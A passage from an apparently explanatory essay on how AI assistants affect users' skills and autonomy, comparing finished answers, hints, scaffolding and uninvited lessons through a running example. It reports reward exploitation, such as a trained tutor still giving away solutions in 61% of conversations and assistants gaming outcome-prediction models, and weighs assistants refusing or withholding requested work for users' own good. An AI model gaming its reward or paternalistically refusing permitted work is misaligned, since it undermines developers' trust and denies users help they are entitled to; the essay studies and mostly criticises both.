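People can therefore prefer an assistant that does less, contrary to the assumption in the hint example. But they may have liked it because it made fewer wrong guesses, not because they wanted to do more of the work. The researchers had also chosen the study's threshold, about 0.06, because people in a pilot liked it, so immediate approval still influenced how much the assistant wrote, even though the training used no ratings.

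The participants worked alone only before they used the assistants, so the study can't show what they could do alone afterwards. Empower's training doesn't take this into account either. It treats text as unimportant if a language model can predict it, but a beginner may need to practise writing that text. Any good model can predict each step of adding 3/5 and 1/4, so an assistant trained this way might complete the whole sum for a pupil who is just learning to add fractions. Text that is hard to predict can also be unimportant, such as an arbitrary variable name.

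*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard definition of empowerment for ignoring the limits of people's reasoning and whether they reach their goals. A beginner facing a blank file has an enormous number of options but may not know how to use any of them.

### Training on what happens later

The most direct remedy is to measure users' later success and give it some weight in training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest following up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation to ask how things turned out. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate their assistants, and train on them only after checking that they are a valid measure.

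It would be hard to learn from these answers. If Ruth gets 200 replies from the assistant in a month and then gives one poor presentation alone, it is unclear which replies should lose points, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Her presentation may also have gone badly because she slept poorly. Anderson and colleagues discuss training another model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation, which would give the developer a score straight away. But the assistant could then learn to exploit the errors in that prediction, as it can with a preference model. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes a similar system for lost skills, which looks for signs of deskilling in what users write and feeds them back into training. The assistant could learn to exploit that system's errors too.

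There are also objections of principle. Follow-up questions can invade people's privacy, and a company that withholds an answer for Ruth's own good is deciding for her that she ought to learn. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the assistant does the task, thinks it through with them or challenges them, and overrule it at any time.

They focus mainly on personal advice, and consider immediate preferences a reasonable target for coding and many other work tasks. That exemption seems too broad. The programmers who learned least about Trio were doing ordinary coding tasks, and an assistant that wrote all their code gave them just what they had asked for.

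Researchers have made the most progress with AI tutors, because tutors are meant to help students succeed later, and a test can measure that. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the reward combined a simulated student's success after the conversation with a score for good teaching. But the student attempted the same problem again and could still see what the tutor had written, so a tutor could get the highest success score by stating the answer. Only the teaching score discouraged this.

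Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made the test more like an exam. Their simulated student, a small language model, attempted a new version of the problem after the conversation. The researchers hid everything the tutor had written, so the student could use only its own notes. They calculated the learning gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

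If the student solved the new problem 40% of the time before the conversation and 70% afterwards, the gain would be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. (When the student got worse, they used the plain difference.)

Giving away answers no longer improved the student's result, but it didn't lower the reward either, so training didn't discourage it. A tutor trained on this reward alone still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same learning gain. The researchers had to add a penalty for any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false.

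This suggests that even a good measure of later success may not be enough. In the example with Ruth's slide, if the full answer and the hint had the same total value, training would not favor either, and an assistant that started out giving full answers would keep giving them.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to people, because the simulated student doesn't get bored, feel insulted or lose confidence, and has no memory beyond the conversation. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such systems, concludes that immediate rewards are easy to exploit, while delayed ones are closer to real learning but noisy and dependent on the simulation. It also describes a five-month high school trial that combined an AI tutor with practice problems chosen to suit each student. Students who got problems chosen this way did better on a final exam without help than students who got the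 problems in a fixed order. The trial measured the right outcome, but it tested the choice of problems, not what the tutor said.

The tutor trained by Macina and colleagues learned some good habits that were not part of its reward. It more than doubled how often it asked the student to justify a step. But it also stopped withdrawing its support in ways such as setting work for the student to do alone. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor could not be rewarded for preparing the student to solve the next one without its help.

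## What kind of help builds the user's own ability?

Human teachers have to get a pupil through today's exercise and also make sure the pupil can manage without them in the exam, a problem that Macina's tutor failed to solve. They usually give part of a solution and leave the pupil to do the rest.

Experiments only partly support giving hints instead of answers. Students who had asked for help felt more capable after getting hints than after getting answers, but they did no better on later puzzles. Children who got a hint because an adult had decided they needed one felt about as incompetent as children who got the answer.

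### Hints and full answers

Nadler and Halabi, in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, distinguish two kinds of help. Dependency-oriented help provides a full solution to the problem. Autonomy-oriented help is partial and temporary, such as instructions or a hint. Ruth's twelve finished slides were dependency-oriented help. A list of questions the client is likely to ask would be autonomy-oriented, since she would still have to answer them.

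In their account, helpers give full solutions to people they believe can't manage alone, and hints to people they believe can manage with the right tools. People do seem to help in roughly this way. In experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), participants thought that low-status help seekers lacked ability and gave them full solutions, but gave high-status seekers the tools to solve the problem. Ruth would therefore have some reason to take a full solution from a colleague as a sign of a low opinion of her, but less reason to take one that way from a chatbot that gives full answers to everyone.

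In an experiment reported in *The Psychological Impact of Receiving Aid* (Alvarez Durnov, 2021), 87 students in Amsterdam worked on ten logic puzzles and could ask for up to two help cards on each. The cards were supposedly written by a trained fellow student. Half of the students got cards with hints, and the other half got cards with the answer.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Hints | Answers |
|---|---|---|
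| Felt competent | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Felt respected | 4.42 | 2.73 |
| Felt positive about asking for help | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Liked the help | 5.13 | 2.55 |
| Found that the help led directly to a correct solution | 4.22 | 6.22 |

The students felt moderately more competent with hints than with answers (d ≈ 0.4), and they preferred hints even though they recognised that answers solved the puzzles better. But people who volunteer for a puzzle experiment have little use for the answers, whereas Ruth has a use for finished slides. The experiment also had no group without help, so it can't show whether hints raised students' sense of competence or answers lowered it.

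Hints did not make the students measurably better at the task. They solved an average of 4.6 out of ten new puzzles without help, and the kind of help they had received earlier made no significant difference.

By the end of the session, the difference in felt competence had also disappeared. After the unaided puzzles, the students wrote their own help cards for three puzzles they had solved. Their average competence rating rose to 4.59 among those given answers and 4.49 among those given hints. Alvarez Durnov attributes the rise to helping others. However, everyone in this analysis had also just solved at least three puzzles alone, which Bandura would expect to raise self-efficacy by itself. Either way, getting answers did no lasting harm to the students' confidence once they had succeeded on their own.

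### When a hint is discouraging too

*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine, some of whom got no help. The children worked on six puzzles and were told they had solved three, whatever their real score. The computer then told each child that a researcher had decided they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help on the next puzzle. Each child saw one of these messages at random.

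In the combined results, children who got the answer rated their ability at the puzzles 0.32 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 6, than children who got no help. Children who got a hint rated theirs 0.29 points lower. Both effects are fairly small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. In the third experiment, the children then chose between easy and difficult puzzles, and both helped groups picked about 0.75 fewer difficult ones out of four than the group that got no help. The helped groups did not give up significantly sooner on an unsolvable puzzle.

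The second experiment, held over video calls during the pandemic, found no effect on how capable the children felt. The researchers suspect that the children were distracted or wanted to look good on camera. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. Alternatively, the effect may depend on having a researcher nearby, in which case it might be weaker with a program.

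The message that came with the help may have mattered more than the help itself. The computer had told every child that some children need help and others don't. Telling a child "you need a hint" therefore implied a lack of ability, while telling a child that they needed no help was a compliment. In the speech experiments described earlier, advice did no harm when the helper said it wasn't needed. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an assistant gains little by switching from answers to hints if it introduces the hints with "It looks like you're struggling."

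The children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint. Afterwards, 26% of those who got the answer misreported the help they had received, compared with 12% of those who got a hint. Most of those who misreported it said they had received no help at all.

None of the children had asked for help. Sierksma and Shutts (2025) point out in *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood* that children who know how and when to ask for help do better in school.

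### Supporting autonomy

Nadler's term "autonomy-oriented" covers both leaving people some of the work and leaving them the choice, and help can do one without the other. In a field study in Panama, Alvarez Durnov compared poor families who received aid as cash with families who received vouchers for food and household goods. She counted cash as autonomy-oriented help, and those who received it reported more autonomy and empowerment. Cash doesn't teach anyone a skill, but it lets people decide what to buy. A hint can give people practice but less choice, as it would if Ruth wanted a finished chart and got a lesson on charts.

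In self-determination theory, "autonomy support" means helping or instructing people in ways that leave them feeling that their actions are their own. Its main practices are taking the person's point of view, offering real choices, giving reasons and avoiding controlling language.

| Practice | What an assistant could write to Ruth | What it should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Take her view | "With an hour left, the recommendation probably matters more than the layout." | "This draft needs a lot of work." |
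| Offer real choices | "I can write this slide, comment on yours or explain how to pick a chart." | "Ready to start the exercise?" |
| Give reasons | "The forecast depends on the costs, so the client may want those first." | "Put the costs first." |
| Avoid controlling language | "You could try a version first if you want the practice." | "You should really do this yourself." |

If Ruth obeyed the last of the messages to avoid because she felt guilty, she would be more independent but less autonomous. The theory predicts that she would then take less interest in the work, but this prediction comes from research on parents, teachers and managers. A user who can close the window at any time may simply find the message annoying.

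### How scaffolding works

Scaffolding is temporary support that fits the learner's level. It adds to these ideas a schedule for giving and withdrawing help. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in a 1976 study of how a tutor helped small children build a pyramid from wooden blocks. A tutor who scaffolds goes through four steps.

1. **Diagnose.** The tutor finds out what the learner can already do. The assistant might ask Ruth what the client should decide after seeing her slides. If she can answer easily, her problem is probably the layout and not the argument.
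2. **Support at the right level.** The tutor gives the least help that gets the learner moving. A common rule is to become more specific after a failure and less specific after a success. The assistant could first ask which slide contains the main point, then suggest moving that slide, and only then propose an order.
3. **Withdraw.** As Ruth improves, the assistant stops suggesting an order and only comments on hers.
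4. **Hand over.** Ruth plans a presentation alone and checks it herself. Without this step, neither she nor anyone else knows whether the first three worked.

Diagnosis is difficult when software has access only to what the user types. Some systems treat a pause as a sign that the user is stuck, but the user may be thinking. In the puzzle study described earlier, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by letting users set the length of the pause themselves. They also describe a study by Kuang and colleagues in which people tested software for usability with an AI's help. The timing of the AI's suggestions did not significantly affect how well people did, but they preferred suggestions that came just after a possible problem, which is probably when a human tutor would speak too.

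To withdraw its help, an assistant must also remember how much the user needed last time. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant with a simple version of this memory. Each morning for two weeks, it asked 12 graduate students about their plans, and in the evening it used their answers to ask how those plans had gone. A writing assistant could similarly begin its help with Ruth's second presentation by returning to the point she found hard in the first.

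### The assistance dilemma

The hardest part of scaffolding is deciding how much help to give, because nobody knows the right amount in advance. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on computer tutors for mathematics, called this the assistance dilemma. Students who get too much help lose the practice, while those who get too little waste time on approaches that lead nowhere and may give up.

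Suppose Ruth has an hour to practise putting slides in a sensible order (the numbers are invented). Without help, each attempt takes her 30 minutes and succeeds one time in four. With a hint, each takes 10 minutes and succeeds three times in four. The assistant can also give her the order outright in one minute.

| Help | Attempts in an hour | Orders that she works out successfully |
|---|---|---|
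| None | 2 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 |
| A hint | 6 | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 |
| The full answer | 60 | 0 |

She gets the most successes of her own with the hint, although each is partly due to it. The best level of help changes as she learns. Once she can find a good order in 10 minutes without a hint, the hint only gives her what she would have worked out anyway. The last row slightly understates the value of full answers, because a complete beginner may learn a lot from studying a few good examples before trying anything.

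Teachers have debated for decades whether students need more instruction or more discovery. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that neither is best in general, and that researchers should instead work out the best level of help for a given goal and state of knowledge. This is sensible, and it means that "give hints" is incomplete advice. It also means that an assistant can't pick the right level for Ruth without information about what she can do or whether she wants to learn.

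### Three replies to one request

Suppose Ruth has to end her next presentation with a recommendation about the client's warehouses, and she asks the assistant to write that slide. The assistant could reply in three ways.

- **A finished answer.** The assistant writes a slide that recommends closing the smallest warehouse, with three supporting points.
- **A refusal until she tries.** It tells her to write her own version first and promises feedback.
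- **Help that leaves her the key step.** It lays out the slide and adds a table of costs and delivery times. It notes that the smallest warehouse is the most expensive per delivery but the only one that reaches the northern shops in a day. It leaves the recommendation blank, asks which of the two matters more to the client, and offers to draft a recommendation if she would rather have one.

| Reply | Skill | Self-efficacy | Control |
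|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | Less practice. Experiments in maths and programming support this prediction. | Lower if she merely pastes it in, as in one writing experiment. It could rise if she takes the credit, which is untested. | She chose to ask, but the assistant chose the recommendation. |
| Refusal | More practice if she tries, none if she opens another chatbot. Untested. | A success would raise it and a failure could lower it. Untested for this kind of refusal. | Low, because the assistant has overruled her request. Untested. |
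| Key step left to her | Practice in making recommendations, but none in building tables. Trials of hints are encouraging but mixed. | Probably higher than after a finished answer. Whether it would be higher than with no help is untested. | High, because she makes the decision and can still ask for a draft. Untested. |

The third reply is the most promising, but the evidence for it is indirect. The hint users in the fractions experiments and the pupils with the GPT-4 tutor did only as well as people who had no AI. The strongest argument for the third reply is therefore that it avoids the drawback of the finished answer while still saving Ruth an hour of formatting.

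How well this works depends on which step the assistant leaves to the user. If Ruth is good at recommendations but has never built a cost table, an assistant that builds the table has done the part she needed to practise. It could ask her which step to leave, but a beginner may not know. For a decision like this one, it can at least leave open whatever depends on her judgment or the client's priorities, because she will have to defend those choices in the meeting.

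The reply also should not suggest that Ruth is incapable. "I've left the recommendation to you, since you know the client" gives a true reason unrelated to her ability. "I've left this blank so that you can learn" implies that she has something to learn, which she may not have asked to hear.

Users with a deadline would probably react worst to a refusal. In *Dependency-Oriented Versus Autonomy-Oriented Help*, Shi, Dai and colleagues ran three experiments on help between groups. They found that people saw helpers who gave full solutions as less warm and less competent, especially when the helper had ignored a request for autonomy-oriented help. People may therefore care about getting the kind of help they asked for. The experiments didn't test the reverse case, where someone asks for a full solution and gets autonomy-oriented help, but an assistant that answers a request for a slide with a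 writing exercise also ignores what the user asked for.

### Reflective questions or suggested sentences

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a writing assistant. The 401 participants spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for, and some wrote this as a letter to a particular person. In the co-writing version, the assistant suggested the next words whenever the writer paused for about a second. In the scaffolding version, it asked questions instead of adding text, for example how a friendship had influenced the writer's hobby. A question appeared after 20 seconds of inactivity or on request.

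Writers' self-efficacy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers asked about it only after the writing, and every participant had AI, so it is unclear whether either version raised or lowered it. The versions may also have differed less in practice than in design. Writers accepted only 12% of the suggested continuations in letters and 18% in the other texts, so many in the co-writing group probably still did most of the writing.

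The evidence on ownership is slightly clearer. On a slider that divided ownership between "me" and the AI, people who got questions assigned themselves a larger share. The groups did not differ on a separate questionnaire about whether the text felt like their own, or in their ratings of control. Within the co-writing group, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership (a correlation of −0.43). Accepting text may have weakened their sense of ownership, or people who cared less about the text may have accepted more suggestions.

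The assistant's questions seemed to make some people think. In written comments, 12% of the scaffolding group said the assistant had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of the co-writing group. But people found co-writing, in which the assistant did more of the work, easier to use. Their positive feelings also rose slightly more with it, which matters if the purpose of gratitude writing is to cheer people up.

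The study did not test what people could write afterwards without AI. It also varied both the timing and the content of the help, so some of the differences could come from waiting one second instead of twenty.

### Learning modes and developers' guidelines

In 2025, the main AI companies added settings that make their general assistants behave more like tutors. The assistant asks questions, explains in steps and tries to lead the user to the answer. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April, first for universities and later for all users. OpenAI followed in July with study mode for ChatGPT, and Google in August with Guided Learning for Gemini. Anthropic also added a learning style to its programming assistant, Claude Code, in which the assistant leaves short pieces of code for the user to write. Much like the third reply above, the assistant does the routine work and leaves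 a chosen part to the user.

These modes mainly provide the second step of scaffolding. They can do some diagnosis by asking what the user already knows. Withdrawing help is harder, because the user may start each problem in a new conversation and decides whether the handover happens.

Trials of purpose-built tutors provide only limited evidence about modes like ChatGPT's study mode. The pupils in Turkey could not switch their tutor to a version that gave answers, whereas a ChatGPT user can leave study mode mid-problem. A fair trial would have to offer students the mode, let them turn it off, and later test all of them without AI, including those who never used it.

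The companies' published guidelines also cover reliance outside these modes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude should just provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest.

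This standard is close to autonomy as Ryan and Deci define it. But an assistant can't tell from Ruth's request for twelve slides what she would think of it in a year. The programmers who felt "lazy", for instance, regretted their approach only afterwards.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, leaves more of the decision to whoever builds the product. In one example, a developer has told a model acting as a maths tutor to give hints, and the model should keep doing so even if the pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section telling its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Emotional reliance is a different problem from losing a skill, since Ruth could feel no attachment to ChatGPT and still lose her ability to plan a presentation.

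### Would people leave such help switched on?

An obvious objection is that people want answers, find questions irritating and will turn off any mode that withholds what they asked for. There is some evidence for this. In the fractions experiments, most people who had an assistant used it mainly to get answers. In the gratitude study, 15% of the scaffolding group said that they had not needed the assistant or had barely used it, compared with 8% of the co-writing group. Only 110 of the 199 people in the scaffolding group rated even one question as helpful or unhelpful. (Technical faults account for some of this, since 16% reported that the assistant was missing or showed errors.)

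But people don't always choose answers when hints are equally easy to get. In one of Nadler and Halabi's experiments, 56 Israeli high school students could ask a student from a more prestigious school for help with three arithmetic problems, which in fact had no solution. For each problem, they chose to ask for the answer, a hint or no help. In three of the four groups, students asked for 1.2 to 1.4 answers on average, and the published figures imply that they asked for about as many hints.

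Nobody in the fourth group asked for an answer. These students had read an article praising their own school and had learned that it was catching up with the other school. They asked for hints on about 1.7 problems on average and worked on the rest without help. People may therefore prefer hints when they care about proving themselves, although a student facing a rival has more pride at stake than Ruth does alone with a chatbot.

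Users often seem to be irritated by how an assistant behaves rather than by having work left to them. The graduate students in the study by Abbas and colleagues sometimes accepted the planning assistant's suggestions or negotiated over them, but they also resisted or stopped engaging. The researchers traced many of these breakdowns to the assistant being rigid, moving on before the student had finished, and promising things it couldn't do. A better-designed assistant could avoid all three faults and still ask questions. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't show how common such reactions are.

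Many writers in the gratitude study who liked the assistant said it was because they had a choice. About one in five people in each group, whether they got suggested sentences or reflective questions, mentioned without being asked that the help was optional or left them in control. Some of the complaints were about a lack of choice. One person who got questions said that reading one made them pause, which set off another question, until "it would snowball". Another wished that the assistant would stay hidden "until I knew I needed it".

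## When should an assistant simply do the task?

Ruth may have good reasons for wanting twelve finished slides, such as covering for a sick colleague or having decided long ago to develop her skills with clients instead of charts. If the assistant asks how she would structure the argument, it replaces her view of what she should learn with its developer's.

An assistant should usually do what people ask, because they are entitled to delegate and losing a skill often does them little harm. It has more reason to ask a question first, or to leave part of the work to the user, when the user is still learning or when the result is meant to express what they think or feel.

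### The case against uninvited lessons

Autonomy includes choosing which tasks to leave to others. Restaurant customers would be annoyed if the waiter offered them a cooking lesson instead of dinner. *Self++* (2026), a framework for designing AI assistance, treats delegation as compatible with autonomy if it is "explicit, revocable, and renegotiable". Ruth's request for slides meets that standard, since she said what she wanted and can change her mind.

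An assistant that teaches Ruth against her wishes is being paternalistic, because it overrides her choice for her own good. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses a milder form called nudging, which steers people's choices without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Koralus thinks it matters whom an AI works for. A health agency may put a warning label on a sugary drink, but few people would hire an agent to show them warnings they dislike. The assistant Ruth pays for is more like the hired agent.

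Koralus also cites a study in which such labels had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people without that problem, who disliked them. Uninvited lessons could likewise mostly affect the wrong users. A conscientious user might lose an hour working through every hint, while the user who most needs the practice switches to another chatbot.

A lesson can also be insulting, because it may imply that the user ought to be more capable. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with research interview experience tried an AI that suggested follow-up questions during an interview. They welcomed it as a tool but didn't want it to assess them. One said that with unrequested feedback on her questions, "suddenly I am in an exam". Another wondered whether he was doing something wrong when the AI told him to move on and he wanted to ask more.

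Clarifying questions also take time. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose benchmark rewards assistants for asking them, accept that experienced users may not want them. Such users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer one useful reply based on a guess.

### Why a request does not settle everything

The reply to this objection is that the choice to delegate doesn't always deserve so much respect. People may not know what they are giving up. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot, for example, did not notice that they had learned less. Delegating can also become a habit without any decision, as when someone who once asked for help with a difficult email now asks for help with all of them. And it can conflict with a person's long-term aims. If Ruth wants a job that requires presenting without preparation, asking for slides may work against her.

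Habits that are harmless now can also become harmful when circumstances change. Koralus gives the example of employees who had little reason to plan for retirement because they could rely on their employer's pension. He thinks their lack of practice probably made it harder to adapt when reforms meant they had to plan.

These problems are real, but they are a weaker reason to refuse a request than they might seem. If Ruth's choice is uninformed, the assistant can inform her, perhaps in a sentence, and then do as she asks. Almost any choice is uninformed or habitual to some degree, so a developer who treated that as a reason to refuse requests could refuse nearly all of them.

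The reply is strongest when the user has stated the longer-term aim herself. Suppose Ruth told the assistant in January that she wanted to make her own slides by the summer, and in May she asks it for twelve finished ones. Reminding her of the plan wouldn't impose anyone else's values on her, but the assistant shouldn't assume that the plan is what she really wants. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, describe how philosophers disagree about such conflicts. On one view, a desire is authentic if the person endorses it on reflection. On another, the immediate desire can be more authentic. Ruth may have made her January plan to please her manager, and her wish to avoid making slides may be her own.

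### A tax form, an exercise and a letter

How much people want to delegate depends heavily on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks. They answered "the entire amount" in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%, with the rest in between. People wanted less automation when they worried that it would make their lives less fulfilling, but whether they trusted the AI mattered much more.

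The survey used imagined tasks, and most participants already liked AI. The researchers conclude that people want an AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say. However, when participants described in their own words how the AI should help, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or a similar power. People who didn't mention it may have taken it for granted or not cared.

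Ruth fills in a tax form once a year and forgets how in between. The objection to teaching is strongest in her case because she doesn't want to learn the rules, some of them will have changed by next year, and she can use the assistant again then.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge things by their own values or to act on those values. For example, they think someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over their life. By this test, Ruth can safely forget which box her interest goes in.

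Whether losing a skill is disempowering depends on the person's circumstances as well as on the skill. A sailor whose GPS fails in the middle of the ocean needs the stars to know where she is, so losing the ability to navigate by them would be disempowering for her. If Ruth became self-employed and had to decide every week which expenses to record, she might also need to understand the rules she can now ignore.

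Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomy by Design*, but they define autonomy differently. They focus on autonomy within a particular area, such as medicine or programming, and think it has two parts: skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments in that area, and authentic values there. Losing a skill therefore reduces autonomy, but they don't think this is always bad. A programmer who has become worse at coding alone may be no worse off if she and an AI now produce better code than she used to. She has given up some control over one task to get better at achieving her larger goals.

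Buijsman and colleagues are more cautious about AI than about calculators, because calculators are very reliable and their serious errors are easier to spot. An assistant can fill in Ruth's tax form wrongly without any sign of trouble, and she is the one who signs it. They recommend warnings that give users a specific reason to doubt a result, though they say evidence that such warnings work is still lacking. The assistant could fill in the whole form and add, "I counted the 800 from your aunt as a gift. If she paid you for work, it may be taxable." Ruth can check that without learning anything else about tax.

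A student pastes in a statistics exercise and asks for the answer. The case against simply giving it is stronger here, because the answer is of almost no use to anyone. The teacher already has it and set the problem so that the student would practise. Buijsman and colleagues think skills need more protection while people are still learning them, which is why children learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators. People who have never learned to code may also be unable to tell what is wrong with an AI's code. A basic grasp of statistics also passes Sharma's test, since people need it to judge whether a claim in the news or in an AI's reply is true.

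A student who asks for the solution to a problem may have solved it already and want to check the result, or may be taking a compulsory course in a subject they will never use. In Wheeler's survey, people rejected automation altogether less often for learning (9.7% of answers) than for any other area of life. But the learning tasks included making flashcards and summarising papers, which students can hand over and still learn the material. The assistant can't tell from the problem alone which kind of request this is. It could ask whether the student wants a hint or the full solution and provide that, unless a school has set up the assistant as a tutor, in which case the school has already made that decision.

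Ruth hasn't spoken to her brother for three years, and she asks the assistant to write him a letter. She may never need to write another like it, so losing the skill matters as little as it did with the tax form. But what she says to him depends on what she feels and values, and the assistant doesn't know whether she wants to apologise, or for what.

Sharma and colleagues use a similar example. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time has an AI write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, the AI has disempowered her, even though she could have written a good one herself. The Claude users who regretted messages it had written for them may have had the same problem.

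*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice about using an AI's text does not by itself give people control over the action. Even if Ruth reads the letter before deciding whether to send it, she could approve a warm, well-written apology without noticing that she doesn't think she was at fault. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it.

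Writing the letter may also help Ruth find out what she wants. Koralus points out that people partly discover their values by making decisions. After three attempts at a first sentence, she might realise that she is still angry, or that she no longer remembers why she was. If the assistant drafted the letter for her, she would skip those attempts and might not realise this.

Kempt and colleagues argue that people become autonomous partly through their relationships, so we should not automate those relationships. But they also think a machine that prompts reflection can help, especially when someone's relationships are oppressive. If Ruth's family is pressing her to apologise, an assistant that asks whether she wants to could support her autonomy better than they do. And some people will never write without a draft. A reasonable compromise is to ask Ruth what she wants her brother to know,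 and then write the letter if she still wants the assistant to. If she has already said that she is sorry about the funeral and wants to invite him in June, she has made the important decisions and the assistant can simply write the letter.

### Giving up work without giving up control

Koralus describes a dilemma. If people refuse AI, they may be unable to cope with the number and difficulty of the decisions of modern life, and so lose agency. He defines agency in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture* as "being able to take effective means to your ends". But if people let AI frame and make more of their decisions, they may lose autonomy, until they are living by what he calls "autocomplete for life".

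Koralus thinks careful design can avoid both losses. He proposes an AI that works like a partner in a philosophical discussion, asking questions that may change people's minds but leave the conclusions to them. This would suit Ruth's letter or her recommendation about the warehouses. It would be maddening for the tax form, and Koralus accepts that people can't consider every choice and need some defaults.

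The interviewers' experience suggests that people can sometimes gain control by handing over work. Each interviewer conducted one interview without AI, one with an AI that provided summaries and keywords on request, and one with an AI that suggested complete questions without being asked. Several interviewers found that when the AI kept track of what the other person had said, they could pay more attention to where the conversation was going. The researchers call this an "agency paradox" because these interviewers gained control over the interview as a whole by giving up control over routine parts of it.

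Other interviewers had the opposite experience with the same tool. One man didn't want to hand over his note-taking because he was still trying to memorise everything. A woman felt that an AI that took away her mental effort also took away her control. Another still felt in control but more scattered, because "I am controlling more things". The interviewers differed on which tasks were routine and which were part of the job.

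Interviewers came up with about six follow-up questions of their own per interview with or without AI, and those with AI asked about three more from it. The researchers conclude that the AI's questions did not replace the interviewers' own. But the interviews with AI were longer, and interviewers using it asked only 4.5 to 4.7 of their own questions per ten minutes, compared with about 5.8 without it. The AI may therefore have displaced some of their thinking, although the extra questions also took up time. The interviews were simulations in which a research assistant played the interviewee, so a bad question had no consequences.

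### When is a question worth asking?

The user's stated aim should usually decide whether an assistant simply does the task. "Write this" and "help me get better at writing this" are different requests. Without a stated aim, an assistant has to guess, because the same equation could come from a student or from an engineer with a deadline.

It also matters whether the person will need the skill when the assistant isn't there. Ruth will have to answer her client's questions about the forecast, but she won't have to fill in a tax form without help. If the result expresses her values, the assistant needs to know what they are, even if she doesn't want to learn how to do the task.

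Finally, asking has a cost, which falls on everyone who gets the question. Suppose that p is the share of users who would change their request if the assistant asked, b is how much the change would be worth to each of them, and c is the cost of answering. Then:

average gain from asking = p × b − c

The table measures benefits and costs in minutes, and the numbers are invented.

| Request | p | b | c | Average gain |
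|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | 1% | 10 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Statistics exercise | 30% | 20 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Letter to a brother | 20% | 60 | 0.5 | 11.5 |

On these numbers, the assistant should ask about the exercise and the letter but not the tax form. The real values would be hard to estimate, especially for the letter, where minutes are a poor measure of what is at stake. Each question would also probably become more of a burden as people got tired of answering. An assistant could reduce that burden by remembering that Ruth never wants to learn about tax.

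The assistant could also do the task first and offer to explain it afterwards. That would suit the tax form, since Ruth could still ask where a figure came from. It would suit the exercise less well, because the student would already have seen the answer. For the letter, an explanation would be no use if Ruth had already sent it.

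## How could an experiment settle whether conspicuous AI help does harm?

Designers can't decide when an assistant should interrupt Ruth, or how much it should do for her, without knowing which features of its help cause harm. Existing experiments give only rough guidance because they usually change several features at once. An experiment that varied each feature separately would need about 4,300 people and would settle the question for only one kind of task, but it is feasible. Researchers have already registered trials half that size to test parts of the question.

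### Features that change together

A pop-up that offers to make Ruth's slides is unrequested, may imply that she is slow, and would take over the whole task. If she then feels less capable, any of these could be the reason. Harari and Amir acknowledge that their scenarios differed in who initiated the help and also in how it was framed and delivered.

Studies with real assistants have a similar problem. For example, the two chat programs in the Turkish school experiment differed in accuracy as well as in how much of the answer they revealed. The speech experiments did separate the visibility of help from the implication that the person needed it, but the helper was a student and the main outcome was distress.

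### A design with eleven groups

Researchers could recruit office workers who regularly deal with figures and give them twelve short problems about a company's sales. One problem might ask what happened to the average order value when revenue fell from 200,000 to 190,000 and the number of orders rose from 1,000 to 1,250. (It fell by 24%, from 200 to 152.) Participants would earn a small bonus for correct answers, to encourage effort. Most would work with an assistant, whose help would vary in three ways.

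| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user presses a help button | The assistant steps in when the user pauses |
| What it implies | "You seem to be finding this hard." | "You can probably do this without me." |
| How much it does | "The average order fell by 24%." | "Try working out the revenue per order in each year." |

A factorial experiment uses every combination of the versions, which here makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. A ninth group gets no help.

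All eight helped groups know they are being helped, so the researchers need two more groups to test whether noticing the help matters. Both get the same hint as soon as each problem appears, with no remark about their ability. In one group the hint comes from the assistant, and in the other it is part of the problem's wording, so it doesn't look like help. At the end, the researchers ask people whether they received any help, to check that the disguise worked.

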